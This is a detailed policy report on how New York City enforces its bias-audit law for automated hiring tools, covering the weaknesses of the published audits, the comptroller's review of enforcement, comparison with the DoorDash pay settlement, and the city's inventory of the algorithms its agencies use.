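If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data other than records of real use. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, so that best practices can develop. The audit summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was generated or obtained. DCWP's guidance also suggests test data for employers that do not collect applicants' demographic details, such as race or sex, so they can still obtain an audit.

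Gerchick and colleagues found that 75 percent of the 44 audit reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. They could not identify the data source for the other 9 percent. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores contain no information about the tool, and in a large sample they would give every group about the same rate, however biased the tool was. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

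The rule also sets no limit on the age of the data, so an employer can meet the annual audit requirement without examining newer hiring data. Some reports from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's report.

### Small groups and the 2 percent exclusion

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in the category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the omission. DCWP added this exception in the final rule, and *Null Compliance* attributes it to concern that small samples would distort the results.

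A small group can have a low ratio by chance, even when the tool is fair. If a tool gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of advancing, four or fewer applicants in a group of 12 will advance about 19 percent of the time. The group's ratio would then be 0.67 or less when compared with a large group in which exactly half advance, well below four-fifths. In an audit with 14 combined categories, one or two such results would not be surprising even from a fair tool.

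But the exception depends on a group's share of the data, while the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. In DCWP's culture-fit example, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are 2.4 percent of the 168 applicants, so the auditor is not allowed to exclude them. Three of the four scored above the median. If only two had, their ratio would have been 0.67 instead of 1.00. In a data set as large as the one Filippi and colleagues studied, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,500 people, which is easily enough for a reliable rate.

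*Null Compliance* found that employers had used this exclusion to omit 20 percent of ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) compared the 2 percent threshold with New York's population in the 2020 census. Native American and Pacific Islander men and women each make up about 0.1 percent of the city or less, and multiracial men and women each make up less than 2 percent. If a firm's applicants mirrored the city, its auditor could leave out six of the 14 combined categories.

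### What the published audits contain

Employers and vendors have published few audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of the 116 audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Within the audits, 23 percent of the individual comparisons (by sex, by race, or by the two combined) included a ratio below 0.8, and none of these was a comparison by sex alone.

In 41 percent of the comparisons that included a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for a group of White applicants. In the other 59 percent, the disadvantaged group and the group with the highest rate both varied, with no clear trend. Some of this variation would be expected by chance in small groups.

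*Null Compliance* appears to contradict these findings. It reports that 96 percent of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Elsewhere it counts nine ratios below 0.8, which is about 2 percent, so its own figures do not quite match. Either way, low ratios were rare. The two studies counted different things:

| | Gerchick and colleagues | *Null Compliance* |
|---|---|---|
| Search period | July 2023 to November 2024 | Fall 2023 |
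| Material | 116 audits in 44 reports | 13 different reports |
| Unit counted | An audit | A single ratio |
| Result | 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8 | 96% of ratios were above 0.8 |

Both results can be true of the same tools. Suppose there are ten audits with 23 ratios each, and five of the audits each contain one ratio below 0.8. Half of the audits then have a low ratio, but only five of the 230 ratios, or about 2 percent, are low. Counting individual ratios also makes the results look better because at least three in every full audit are 1.0 by definition. The two samples also differ, because the later search found many more reports.

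The count by audit is more useful to an applicant, who could belong to the group that does badly. But it tends to exaggerate bias, because an audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one by accident. Neither count can show how many of the tools used in New York are biased, because employers may be more willing to publish good results. In interviews reported in *Null Compliance*, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

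Some audits also contained mistakes or departed from the official formula. In 54 percent of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to divide by a lower rate. Other reports gave selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The state comptroller has also found defects in posted audits.

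Companies nevertheless described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and showed every result as green on a traffic-light display.

### Auditors' independence and access to data

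DCWP permanently bars people who helped to build, distribute or use a tool from auditing it. Its bans on employment and financial ties apply only during the audit. The firm under audit can still choose and pay its auditor, and the auditor can hope for more business later. The city does not license or approve auditors.

Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues all worked for BABL AI, a firm that conducts these audits. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), they warn of "opinion shopping", a term from financial accounting for choosing the auditor most likely to give a favorable opinion. An auditor that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing clients to one that does not.

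The published reports neither confirm nor rule out opinion shopping. Eleven audit firms worked on the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI together produced 56 percent of them. Almost all the 2024 reports that the researchers could match with a 2023 report had the same auditor. That gives no sign that companies switched auditors to get a better result, but a company that was happy with its first audit had no reason to switch.

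Auditors also depend on others for their evidence. *Null Compliance* reports that auditors, like employers, usually cannot inspect the vendor's code and training data directly. The law does not specify how much access an auditor must have, and the published reports rarely mentioned how much the auditor had. An auditor can calculate the required impact ratios from a table of applicants and outcomes, without access to the software, but needs much more information to find out why a ratio is low or whether the table is complete.

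Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require vendors to let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, without revealing the model's internal settings. Cen and Alur identify a more basic gap, which is that the rule does not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or part of that process.

### How auditors defend the method and would change it

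The best argument for the impact ratio is that auditors can calculate it from records employers already have. Many other fairness measures compare a tool's predictions with actual outcomes, which in hiring would require knowing how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit-software company Eticas, accept the city's choice of measure for this reason, but consider it misleading as a verdict on fairness because equal ratios do not show that the software judged individuals properly. A model that ignores race may still use something correlated with it, such as the languages an applicant speaks.

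They would keep the audits but change the rules around them:

- Auditors would use only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. The population figures in some published audits led the two authors to suspect that the data came from elsewhere.
- Auditors would have to report on every group, however small.
- Audits would follow applicants through the whole process, including interviews and offers, because a model's output does not reveal who got the job.
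- Regulators would enforce a standard for the results.
- Regulators would fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems, running the software together with its developers and auditors, to deter firms from supplying false data.

Some of these proposals conflict. A single year of New York data would include fewer people from small groups than a national pool does, so those groups' ratios would vary more by chance. Publishing every group's ratio would help only if auditors also showed how uncertain it was. Random checks do not have this drawback, and they address the risk that a company supplies the wrong data, which better formulas cannot fix. Eticas sells software for these audits, so it would gain from broader requirements, although random checks could also expose its own clients.

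Lam and colleagues want auditors to examine more than numbers. In their method the company runs the tests, and the auditor checks the evidence against published criteria and gives an opinion. The criteria cover three subjects:

- The disparate-impact analysis, including whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant.
- Governance, meaning whether the company has made a particular person or group responsible for the risk of bias.
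- Risk assessment, meaning whether the company has looked for ways in which the tool could cause harm in use.

The risk assessment can change how the auditor interprets the numbers. If recruiters see candidates on numbered pages and mostly contact people on the first page, the auditor should ask whether the company's figures account for who appears there, because a median test would not.

Lam and colleagues argue that auditors judge a test more impartially if they did not run it themselves, and that checking a company's own work is cheaper at scale, but they concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. An opinion from this kind of audit is easy to misread because the main criteria require a company to disclose its impact ratios, not to reach any particular level, so a tool with low ratios could apparently pass. Gerchick and colleagues criticize BABL AI for declaring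 that tools had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published BABL AI audit with a failing result, which could mean that the standard is easy to meet or that companies do not publish failures.

### No duty to act on a bad result

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.33 has the same duties under the law as one whose audit shows 1.0. The culture-fit example in DCWP's rule presents a ratio of 0.33 without comment or a next step.

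*Null Compliance* suggests that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even though any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt.

A fixed minimum of 0.8 would work poorly with the present audit. It would penalize some fair tools because of chance results in small groups, but pass the tool whose top 20 included 18 men and the employer whose ratio of 0.5 was hidden by pooled data. A low ratio could more sensibly trigger a closer examination that uses the employer's own data and real cutoff and tests whether chance could explain the gap. The employer would then have to justify the tool, change it or stop using it.

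## How complaints, investigations and penalties work in practice

Local Law 144 penalizes employers only for a missing audit, summary or notice, and DCWP learns of these breaches mainly through complaints. Before an employer pays a fine, someone outside the company usually has to suspect a breach and report it, the report has to reach DCWP, and DCWP has to establish that the law covers the tool.

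### From a rejection to a complaint

Suppose a woman in Queens applies for a job at a Manhattan bank. Software ranks her 200th out of 300 applicants, the recruiter stops reading after 40, and she gets a standard rejection email. The bank never told her about the software, which is illegal if the software is an AEDT. But a notice from the bank would have been her main way of finding out about the software, so without one she doesn't know she has anything to report.

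If she lived in New Jersey, the bank would not have to give her a notice, because only city residents must receive one, according to an analysis on JD Supra.

She may suspect software anyway, perhaps because the rejection arrived within minutes. She searches the bank's website and finds no audit. She can still complain to DCWP, although the missing audit does not prove a breach because the tool may be exempt. She can use the department's online form, which does not require an account, or call 311, the city's general information and complaint line.

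A job applicant has little to gain from filing a complaint. Local Law 144 sets fines for employers but no compensation for applicants, and a fine would not get them an interview.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told a council committee in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law, and promised to continue its "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The low number could mean that few employers were breaking the law or that few applicants could tell when employers broke it.

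### What the state comptroller's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023, when enforcement began, through June 2025. The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and, according to DLA Piper, called the department's system "ineffective".

Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced many of the bias audits employers have published, so the comptroller's team probably reviewed some of its work.

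The team interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and its Commission on Human Rights. It read DCWP's policies and call-center records, went through the online complaint process, and phoned 311 with test complaints about hiring software. It then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. Finally, it searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for vendors and employers that the law might cover.

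#### The test calls

DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. Its records also omitted what some complaints were about and how they ended, so DCWP could not reliably count its complaints.

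If real callers had the same experience, only one in four phone complaints reached DCWP. But misrouting is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low numbers. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, a summary of the audit for employers, Cunningham and Witt (2026) write that DCWP received "very few" complaints, and four times as many would still be a small number. Misrouting also cannot explain why so few people used the online form. The more likely reason is that most applicants never learned that a tool was being used or that the law existed.

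The auditors found that DCWP had not studied why complaints were so rare and had done minimal outreach. Mayuga testified that the department had held roundtables and sent information to community groups, business associations and elected officials. Timing explains most of the difference between the two accounts. DCWP held its three roundtables in May 2023, before enforcement began, and Cunningham and Witt describe the later outreach as limited.

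#### The 32 companies

The 32 companies had all published bias audits, and DCWP had found their names in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). DCWP's review identified one problem, while the comptroller's team identified at least 17 when it reviewed the same companies.

None of the 17 potential violations had yet been proved. According to Timko and Schmidt, they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A single company could account for several, so at most 17 of the 32 companies, just over half, had a potential violation.

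The difference between one and 17 is better evidence of how well DCWP checks employers than of how well New York's employers comply. Most employers have published no audit, so these 32 were probably among the more careful. A review that starts from published audits also misses employers that have published none.

DLA Piper attributes the weak review to procedural failures. DCWP's reviewers did not use its "Enforcement Workbook", a formal guide to judging possible violations, or consult the Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to give technical help. DCWP needed that help by its own account. Mayuga testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the law.

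A published audit would not show whether the law covers the tool. The comptroller recommended that DCWP interview employers, watch demonstrations of their software and examine its documentation.

### DCWP's reply

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part.

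The department agreed to clarify its filing instructions, train staff across divisions and track each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, check whether employers renew them each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in investigations.

The agency refused to research why complaints were so rare or to build a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the comptroller had found, though it left open reviewing some of them.

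The claim about evidence is weak because DCWP had few ways of finding any. The comptroller did not show widespread non-compliance either, because the 17 potential violations it identified came from a small group of companies that had chosen to publish.

The argument about resources is stronger. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report* counts 1,223 worker complaints to DCWP in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The department opened 396 investigations and assessed $8.4 million in restitution for 7,531 workers. Moving an investigator from wage cases to hiring software would recover nothing for the applicants. DCWP also had only 409 employees for all its work, which includes licensing more than 45,000 businesses.

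But DCWP looks for violations in other fields without waiting for complaints. It carried out 52,892 inspections in fiscal 2025 and referred only 2,954 complaints for inspection, so most inspections probably did not begin with a complaint. An inspector in a shop can see an expired license or an illegal tobacco product, but outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Still, finding companies to investigate takes less work than establishing that weight. The comptroller's team searched existing federal cases for companies that might use covered tools, and DCWP could have done the same.

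DCWP's choices also weaken employers' incentive to publish audits. The department promised to examine published audits more closely and to check that employers renew them, but refused to search for employers that publish nothing. An employer that posts an audit therefore faces more scrutiny than before, while one that posts none faces about the same low risk.

### Whether anyone has paid a fine

It is unclear whether any employer has paid a fine under Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt report that enforcement actions were rare and poorly documented, and that DCWP did not follow up to check that employers had fixed the problems. An enforcement action may be only a warning, and none of the three accounts of the audit mentions a fine. The mayor's management report shows that DCWP collected $813,646 in civil penalties in worker protection cases in fiscal 2025, but its tables do not list the hiring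 law separately.

Because each missed notice counts as a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants over several months could in theory owe close to $1.5 million. But applicants are less likely to discover a missing notice than any other breach, and large potential fines do not deter employers who do not expect DCWP to find out.

Lorelei Salas, a former DCWP commissioner, described this calculation in an interview with Streetsblog NYC (2026) about the department's work in general. She said that unless enforcement is visible and continuous, many companies wait and hope to avoid the city's attention, and some treat the risk as a "cost of doing business".

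### A larger department under Samuel Levine

DCWP replied to the audit while Eric Adams was mayor. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and chose Samuel Levine as commissioner. Levine had run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, where he had a reputation for "creative and uncompromising" compliance actions, according to amNY.

Mamdani pledged to double DCWP's budget. The plans that the city published in February 2026 showed an increase, but a much smaller one:

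| | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, actual | $66.0 million | 409 |
| Fiscal 2026, as planned in September 2025 | $75.1 million | 476 |
| Fiscal 2026, as planned in February 2026 | $85.5 million | 485 |
| Fiscal 2027, as planned in February 2026 | $74.7 million | 485 |

The February plan budgeted 30 percent more for fiscal 2026 than the department spent the previous year. Most of the planned staff growth predates Mamdani, since the September plan already allowed for 476 employees. The department has continued to grow since these early plans. *Don’t Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has expanded DCWP's budget, staff and technical capabilities.

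The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division. According to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, its leader, Sam Krinsky, plans to use data analysis to strengthen wage and hour enforcement. The same skills would help enforce the hiring law. A program could check employers' career pages for audits that are missing or more than a year old, a job that took Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours. This would give investigators a list to start from, though it would not show which employers without audits were breaking the law.

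Levine's department, DCWP, has been willing to act first in other fields. In remarks on settlements with delivery apps, it described a report on how the design of Uber's and DoorDash's apps had cost workers more than $550 million. It had also sent warning letters to the largest app companies and sued a smaller one, Motoclick, and its chief executive.

Levine still considers complaints essential. At a March 2026 press conference about violations of the city's scheduling laws, he said that "we need workers to file complaints with us" and that most people wrongly assume the city can simply look around and identify violations (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). One worker's complaint in the scheduling case had led to restitution for more than 800 people.

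A single complaint under Local Law 144 could have a similar reach, because an employer's missing audit affects every applicant. But a rejected applicant has usually seen only the rejection, and so has less to base a complaint on than a worker in a scheduling case, who has seen the schedule.

There is little public sign so far that the department has used its new capacity to enforce the hiring law. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still said enforcement would tighten if DCWP carried out the comptroller's recommendations. Levine spoke about AI on September 30 at an event that New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026) advertised as a discussion of how the city could use its existing tools. Local Law 144 is one of those tools. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. However,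 the department's largest success concerns pay.

### Why the DoorDash case succeeded

On September 22, 2026, the city announced that the food delivery company DoorDash would pay $131.5 million for breaking the city's minimum pay rules. *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it ‘screwed up’* (Wuthmann, 2026) describes the settlement as the largest labor enforcement action in the city's history. About 260,000 workers will share $115 million. Another $16 million covers penalties and costs, according to *DoorDash to Pay $131.5M* (Giacomazzo).

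The case began with complaints, as a case under Local Law 144 normally would. After the pay rules took effect in 2023, a group of delivery workers told DCWP that DoorDash had underpaid them or paid them late. One of them, Rosendo Tacam of Queens, said the company had not paid him for an entire week.

The results may differ because enforcers of pay laws have records and measurable losses to work from, while enforcers of the hiring law do not. For example, Law360's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M To Settle NYC Delivery Pay Probe* reports that the company had left some trip and waiting time out of its minimum-pay calculations. In simplified form, a worker who spends ten hours on trips and waiting, at a minimum rate of $19.56 an hour, should receive $195.60. If the company leaves out two of those hours, it owes the worker another $39.12. Investigators with the company's data can repeat this calculation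 for every worker.

Hiring software can leave records too, so the point about records is only partly right. To prove that an audit is missing or late, DCWP would need only to show that the law covers the tool, when the employer used it and when it was last audited, if ever. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas.

In a pay case, unlike an AEDT case, DCWP knows whose records to demand. Delivery apps are few and well known, and their workers know which company failed to pay them. Nobody has a list of the employers that use AEDTs.

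The part about losses is stronger. If women have an impact ratio of 0.5 at some employer, you can't tell from that figure which rejected women would otherwise have gotten the job, or what it would have paid. It is even harder to put a dollar figure on a missing audit, since the tool may have treated everyone well. But a precise loss of wages is not essential. In December 2025, Starbucks paid about $35 million after the city accused it of denying thousands of workers stable schedules and cutting their hours arbitrarily. An unstable schedule is harder to price than an unpaid hour, but workers could see the breach for themselves.

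The explanation also leaves out organization and politics. Tacam is a leader of Los Deliveristas Unidos, which delivery workers formed during the pandemic to fight for better pay and conditions, whereas people rejected by the same bank usually do not know one another. DCWP began investigating DoorDash under Adams, but Ligia Guallpa, who directs the Workers' Justice Project, said the case "really accelerated" after Mamdani took office. The law and the company's past records were the same under both mayors, so records alone did not determine how quickly the city acted. Guallpa's group supports delivery workers and approves of the new administration, so her account is sympathetic to both.

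Workers needed an agency to act for them because many of the individual payments were too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The average payment is about $440, but DoorDash puts the median at about $48. DCWP could add up hundreds of thousands of small claims because the pay law entitled each worker to a definite amount. Local Law 144 does not entitle applicants to a definite amount, even when an employer has clearly failed to notify them.

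The settlement also requires DoorDash to give the city its pay data every month for three years, and the city will create an app through which workers can report violations. The city already measures what delivery workers earn, and the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* reports that their average hourly earnings, including tips, have risen from $10.48 to $27.32 since December 2023. Nobody can make a similar calculation for Local Law 144, because employers do not have to send DCWP their audits or report who gets hired.

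DoorDash's case differs because the victims could see the breach, everyone could identify the company, and each victim was owed money. A public register of employers' audits, which Gerchick and colleagues have proposed, would help applicants see breaches and identify the employers responsible. If employers also owed a fixed payment to each applicant they failed to notify, applicants would have a reason to complain.

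### The October hearing and new bills

On October 5, 2026, the full city council held a hearing on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes it as the council's first citywide hearing on the subject. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that testified, reports that the hearing covered a series of bills on AI safeguards. Union leaders and worker advocates spoke, but much of the attention went to catastrophic risks. Former employees of AI companies warned of these risks, and representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta answered questions under oath about them and about their companies' insurance against them.

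The employment proposal that followed was more modest. The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026) describes a bill to study how AI affects the city's own workforce. The study could help the council plan for changes in public jobs, but it would not give applicants to private firms a new way to challenge an AI hiring tool.

A separate bill, the POWER Act, could matter more to applicants. Mamdani and Levine announced in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act* (2026) that the bill would let workers, consumers, small businesses and nonprofits sue companies over unfair business practices instead of depending on city agencies. Salas told The Chief's *Ripped-off workers and tenants would get new rights under Mamdani-backed Council bill* (2026) that, with private lawsuits, these protections would not depend on which administration is in power.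 DCWP's record on the hiring law supports this argument, since applicants have had no other enforcer when the department did little.

The bill was still pending in mid-November, and it may not cover hiring software. The mayor's examples were landlords, lenders to taxi drivers and for-profit schools. The Chief's longer list includes the misclassification of workers and surveillance by technology companies, but not hiring tools. The city's present Consumer Protection Law covers trade practices in the sale, lease, rental or loan of consumer goods and services, which do not include job applications. A second pending bill, the UNCAP Act, would let DCWP act against unconscionable practices without first writing a rule for each. WilmerHale also describes this bill in terms of harm to consumers.

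A right to sue would be more useful to organizations that can investigate many employers at once than to the woman in Queens, who would still not know that software had ranked her. The POWER Act would let nonprofits bring claims on behalf of their members and the public. If the council extended that right to Local Law 144, a group such as the ACLU, which has already helped search for published audits, could sue an employer and ask for the records that show how it used its tool.

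## Public inventories of the AI that cities use

New York City publishes a list of the algorithmic tools that its agencies use. Such a list is called an AI inventory or an algorithm register. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) describes New York as one of a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use. Nobody has a similar list of the New York employers that use AEDTs.

The New York list comes from Local Law 35, which the council passed in December 2021, a month after the hiring law. It largely continued a reporting system that Mayor de Blasio had set up by executive order in 2019.

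### Which tools agencies must report

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022) requires city agencies to report tools that make, or help make, policy decisions that materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. It applies only to tools that use machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method. An agency must report such a tool even if it used it only once in a year. The law excludes basic software, such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers, and tools for purely internal matters, such as ordering office supplies.

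This definition is in one way broader than the one in Local Law 144, because an agency's tool only has to assist with decisions, while coverage under Local Law 144 depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool.

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) collects the reports and gives agencies worked examples of which tools count. An online form that applies eligibility rules from a state law does not count, because the rules do not come from data. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down does not count either, because it has no material effect on the public. A risk score counts if machine learning determined its inputs and the agency uses it to decide who gets a service. A chatbot that answers residents' questions also counts, because OTI treats giving information to the public as a material effect.

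The results can look odd because the list omits a form that uses fixed rules to turn people away but has several entries for software that captions public meetings.

### What an entry contains

Local Law 35 requires six pieces of information about each tool: its name and a brief description, its purpose, the type and source of its data, how the agency uses the results, any vendor's involvement, and the date of first use. OTI's form asks for more, including how often the agency uses the tool and how much the tool can do without a person's approval.

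An agency may withhold information if disclosing it would break another law, endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. It must name the vendor only "when feasible". Agencies withheld the vendor's name in three entries in the latest report, two of which cover facial recognition.

A family that faces eviction and gets only brief help from Homebase, a New York City program that tries to keep people out of homeless shelters, can look up how the program screens applicants. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) shows that Homebase gives points for applicants' answers to a questionnaire and reserves financial assistance and case management for those who score above a threshold. The factors include age, pregnancy, education, employment, eviction and past homelessness. The city last revised the questionnaire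 in 2023, using data from 2013 to 2016.

Workers can override a limited number of results with a supervisor's permission, which is the most useful detail in the entry because the family can ask for an override. But the entry does not give the points, the threshold or the tool's error rate, and it does not explain how to appeal. OTI's form has no field for any test of accuracy or bias, so these gaps appear throughout the inventory. Many entries also describe the training data only as proprietary to the vendor.

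### The 86 tools in the latest report

The latest report, published in March 2026, covers 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before and 31 in 2022. The agencies sort their tools by purpose:

| Purpose | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information presentation | 38 | Meeting captions, ChatGPT, the Fire Department's facial recognition |
| Data management | 21 | Genetic sequencing software, the police department's facial recognition |
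| Resource allocation | 13 | The Homebase score, the matching of students to schools |
| Performance evaluation | 6 | Teacher ratings, cameras that detect loud mufflers |
| Risk management | 5 | Scores for scheduling fire inspections, flood detection |
| Triage | 2 | A search of restaurant reviews for signs of food poisoning |
| Not specified | 1 | The Department of Investigation's facial recognition |

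The categories are a poor guide to how much is at stake. Three agencies use facial recognition to look for suspects, and it appears in three different rows. One of those rows also includes Zoom captions, and another includes software that assembles bacterial genomes.

The total is hard to interpret for a similar reason. More than two dozen entries are for general office software that captions, transcribes, translates, edits images and video, or drafts text, and another 13 are for the public health laboratory's genetic sequencing. Together these make up nearly half the list. At the other extreme, the Administration for Children's Services uses a model to choose about 3,000 of its 50,000 yearly child welfare investigations for an extra quality review. In July 2025, the Department of Correction began classifying newly admitted people as at high or low risk of reoffending so that staff can offer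 extra help to those at high risk.

The total grew mostly because agencies started using new tools. According to the dates in the entries, agencies first used 28 of the 86 tools in 2025, and 12 of those 28 are office software. The other 58 tools are older, but the previous report had only 55 entries, so at least three older tools are new to the list. One is the translation feature on the city comptroller's website, which dates from 2014. The comptroller's office had not reported before.

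Agencies labeled 12 tools "fully autonomous", meaning they act without an employee intervening. Most of these produce captions, translations or answers to questions, and none decides who gets a benefit. The Homebase score is labeled "monitored", meaning the result stands unless an employee overrides it.

### Who checks for missing tools

Agencies certify their own reports. OTI gives them guidance but cannot independently verify every submission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), a summary of an October 2024 council hearing. The office was willing to follow up if someone raised a concern about a particular tool. Local Law 35 sets no penalty for leaving a tool out.

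An official told the same hearing that the city had achieved "100% compliance" for four years. This can only mean that every agency answered, because nobody had checked whether the answers were complete. citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024) also records that reports before 2023 gave both the number of tools the city had identified and the number it reported, so readers could see a gap between them. Later reports give only one number. OTI's Alex Foard attributed the change to the switch from the executive order to Local Law 35.

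The latest report may be incomplete. The Department of Housing Preservation and Development reported no tools, but the Department of Social Services listed a model for predicting harassment of tenants that the housing department built and a city outreach team uses in collaboration with the housing department. The housing department may still have reported correctly, since the law requires agencies to report only the tools they have used.

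Agencies seem to have read the same definition differently, so comparing their totals is risky. Only three offices listed Zoom's automatic captions, although other agencies probably hold captioned meetings too. One agency listed an image it had generated once for an app icon.

Some offices are missing from the latest report. citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024) describes OTI as working with 45 agencies and adding 24 more offices, including the City Council, for a total of 69. The latest report covers 58 and omits the council, which passed the law.

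Even obvious errors can get through OTI's review. The entry for the public schools' help-desk chatbot gives the launch date as August 2023 in one place and August 2022 in another.

### The state comptroller's two audits

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has twice examined how New York City governs its AI. His office's *State Audits by Agency or Authority* lists the first audit under February 16, 2023. That audit covered January 2019 to November 2022, mostly before Local Law 35, and auditors looked closely at four agencies: children's services, police, education and buildings.

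That audit is rare evidence of what an inventory leaves out. In 2020, agencies reported 23 tools to the city, but the public list had 16, according to City & State's *State comptroller*. The Department of Probation's tools were among those left off, because the city had advised the department that it did not need to disclose them. The Department of Education never reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalized lesson plans. Tools in pilot phases could also go undisclosed. The latest report includes several pilots, so the inventory has improved on this point.

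The city published 70 percent of the tools reported to it, but the auditors could not know how many tools agencies had failed to report, so these figures do not measure how complete the inventory is.

Inventories can also miss AI used by contractors. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it used no AI itself, but it allows private facade inspectors to use AI. The department did not consider itself responsible for overseeing that use and kept no record of the tools. Under the department's view of its duties, an AI-assisted inspection could affect a resident without any agency having to list it.

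The auditors also found weaknesses in how agencies tested the tools they did know about. The police department said the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had evaluated its facial recognition software. The auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided what level of accuracy was acceptable. Children's services did better, with detailed records and evidence of steps against bias in its models, but the inventory does not show this difference.

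DiNapoli's follow-up came out on August 27, 2026 and described conditions as of April. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had "partially implemented" all three recommendations from 2023. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and started a process for assessing risks. It had not finished its requirements for approving tools, procedures for data quality, monitoring of accuracy and bias, or definition of acceptable uses.

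In a statement quoted in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), DiNapoli added that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis", so an agency could list a tool without a risk assessment and break no rule.

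OTI replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That reply does not address the finding about completeness, because a list can grow every year and still miss many tools. Even perfect compliance with Local Law 35 would not produce an inventory of all the city's AI, because the law excludes tools without a material effect on the public.

The state has done less than the city to inventory its AI. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), an account of DiNapoli's audit of state agencies, reports that the state had no inventory of its AI systems.

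### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

The GUARD Act creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which could fill several of these gaps. The council passed the package unanimously (City & State, 2025). Local Law 35 reporting is to move into the new office, whose standards will apply to AI that agencies buy as well as AI that they develop (New York City Council, 2025).

The city missed its June 2026 deadline to create the office, as McDonough (2026) reported that July in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* City Hall said around then that the office was moving ahead and had six positions in the budget, but the city had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans when City & State covered the follow-up audit.

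Six people would be a small staff for 86 listed tools. Each would be responsible for about 14, and the staff would also have to look for unlisted tools, write standards and answer complaints. They could still do more than OTI does now if they focused on the few dozen tools that affect how the city treats individuals.

### The MyCity chatbot

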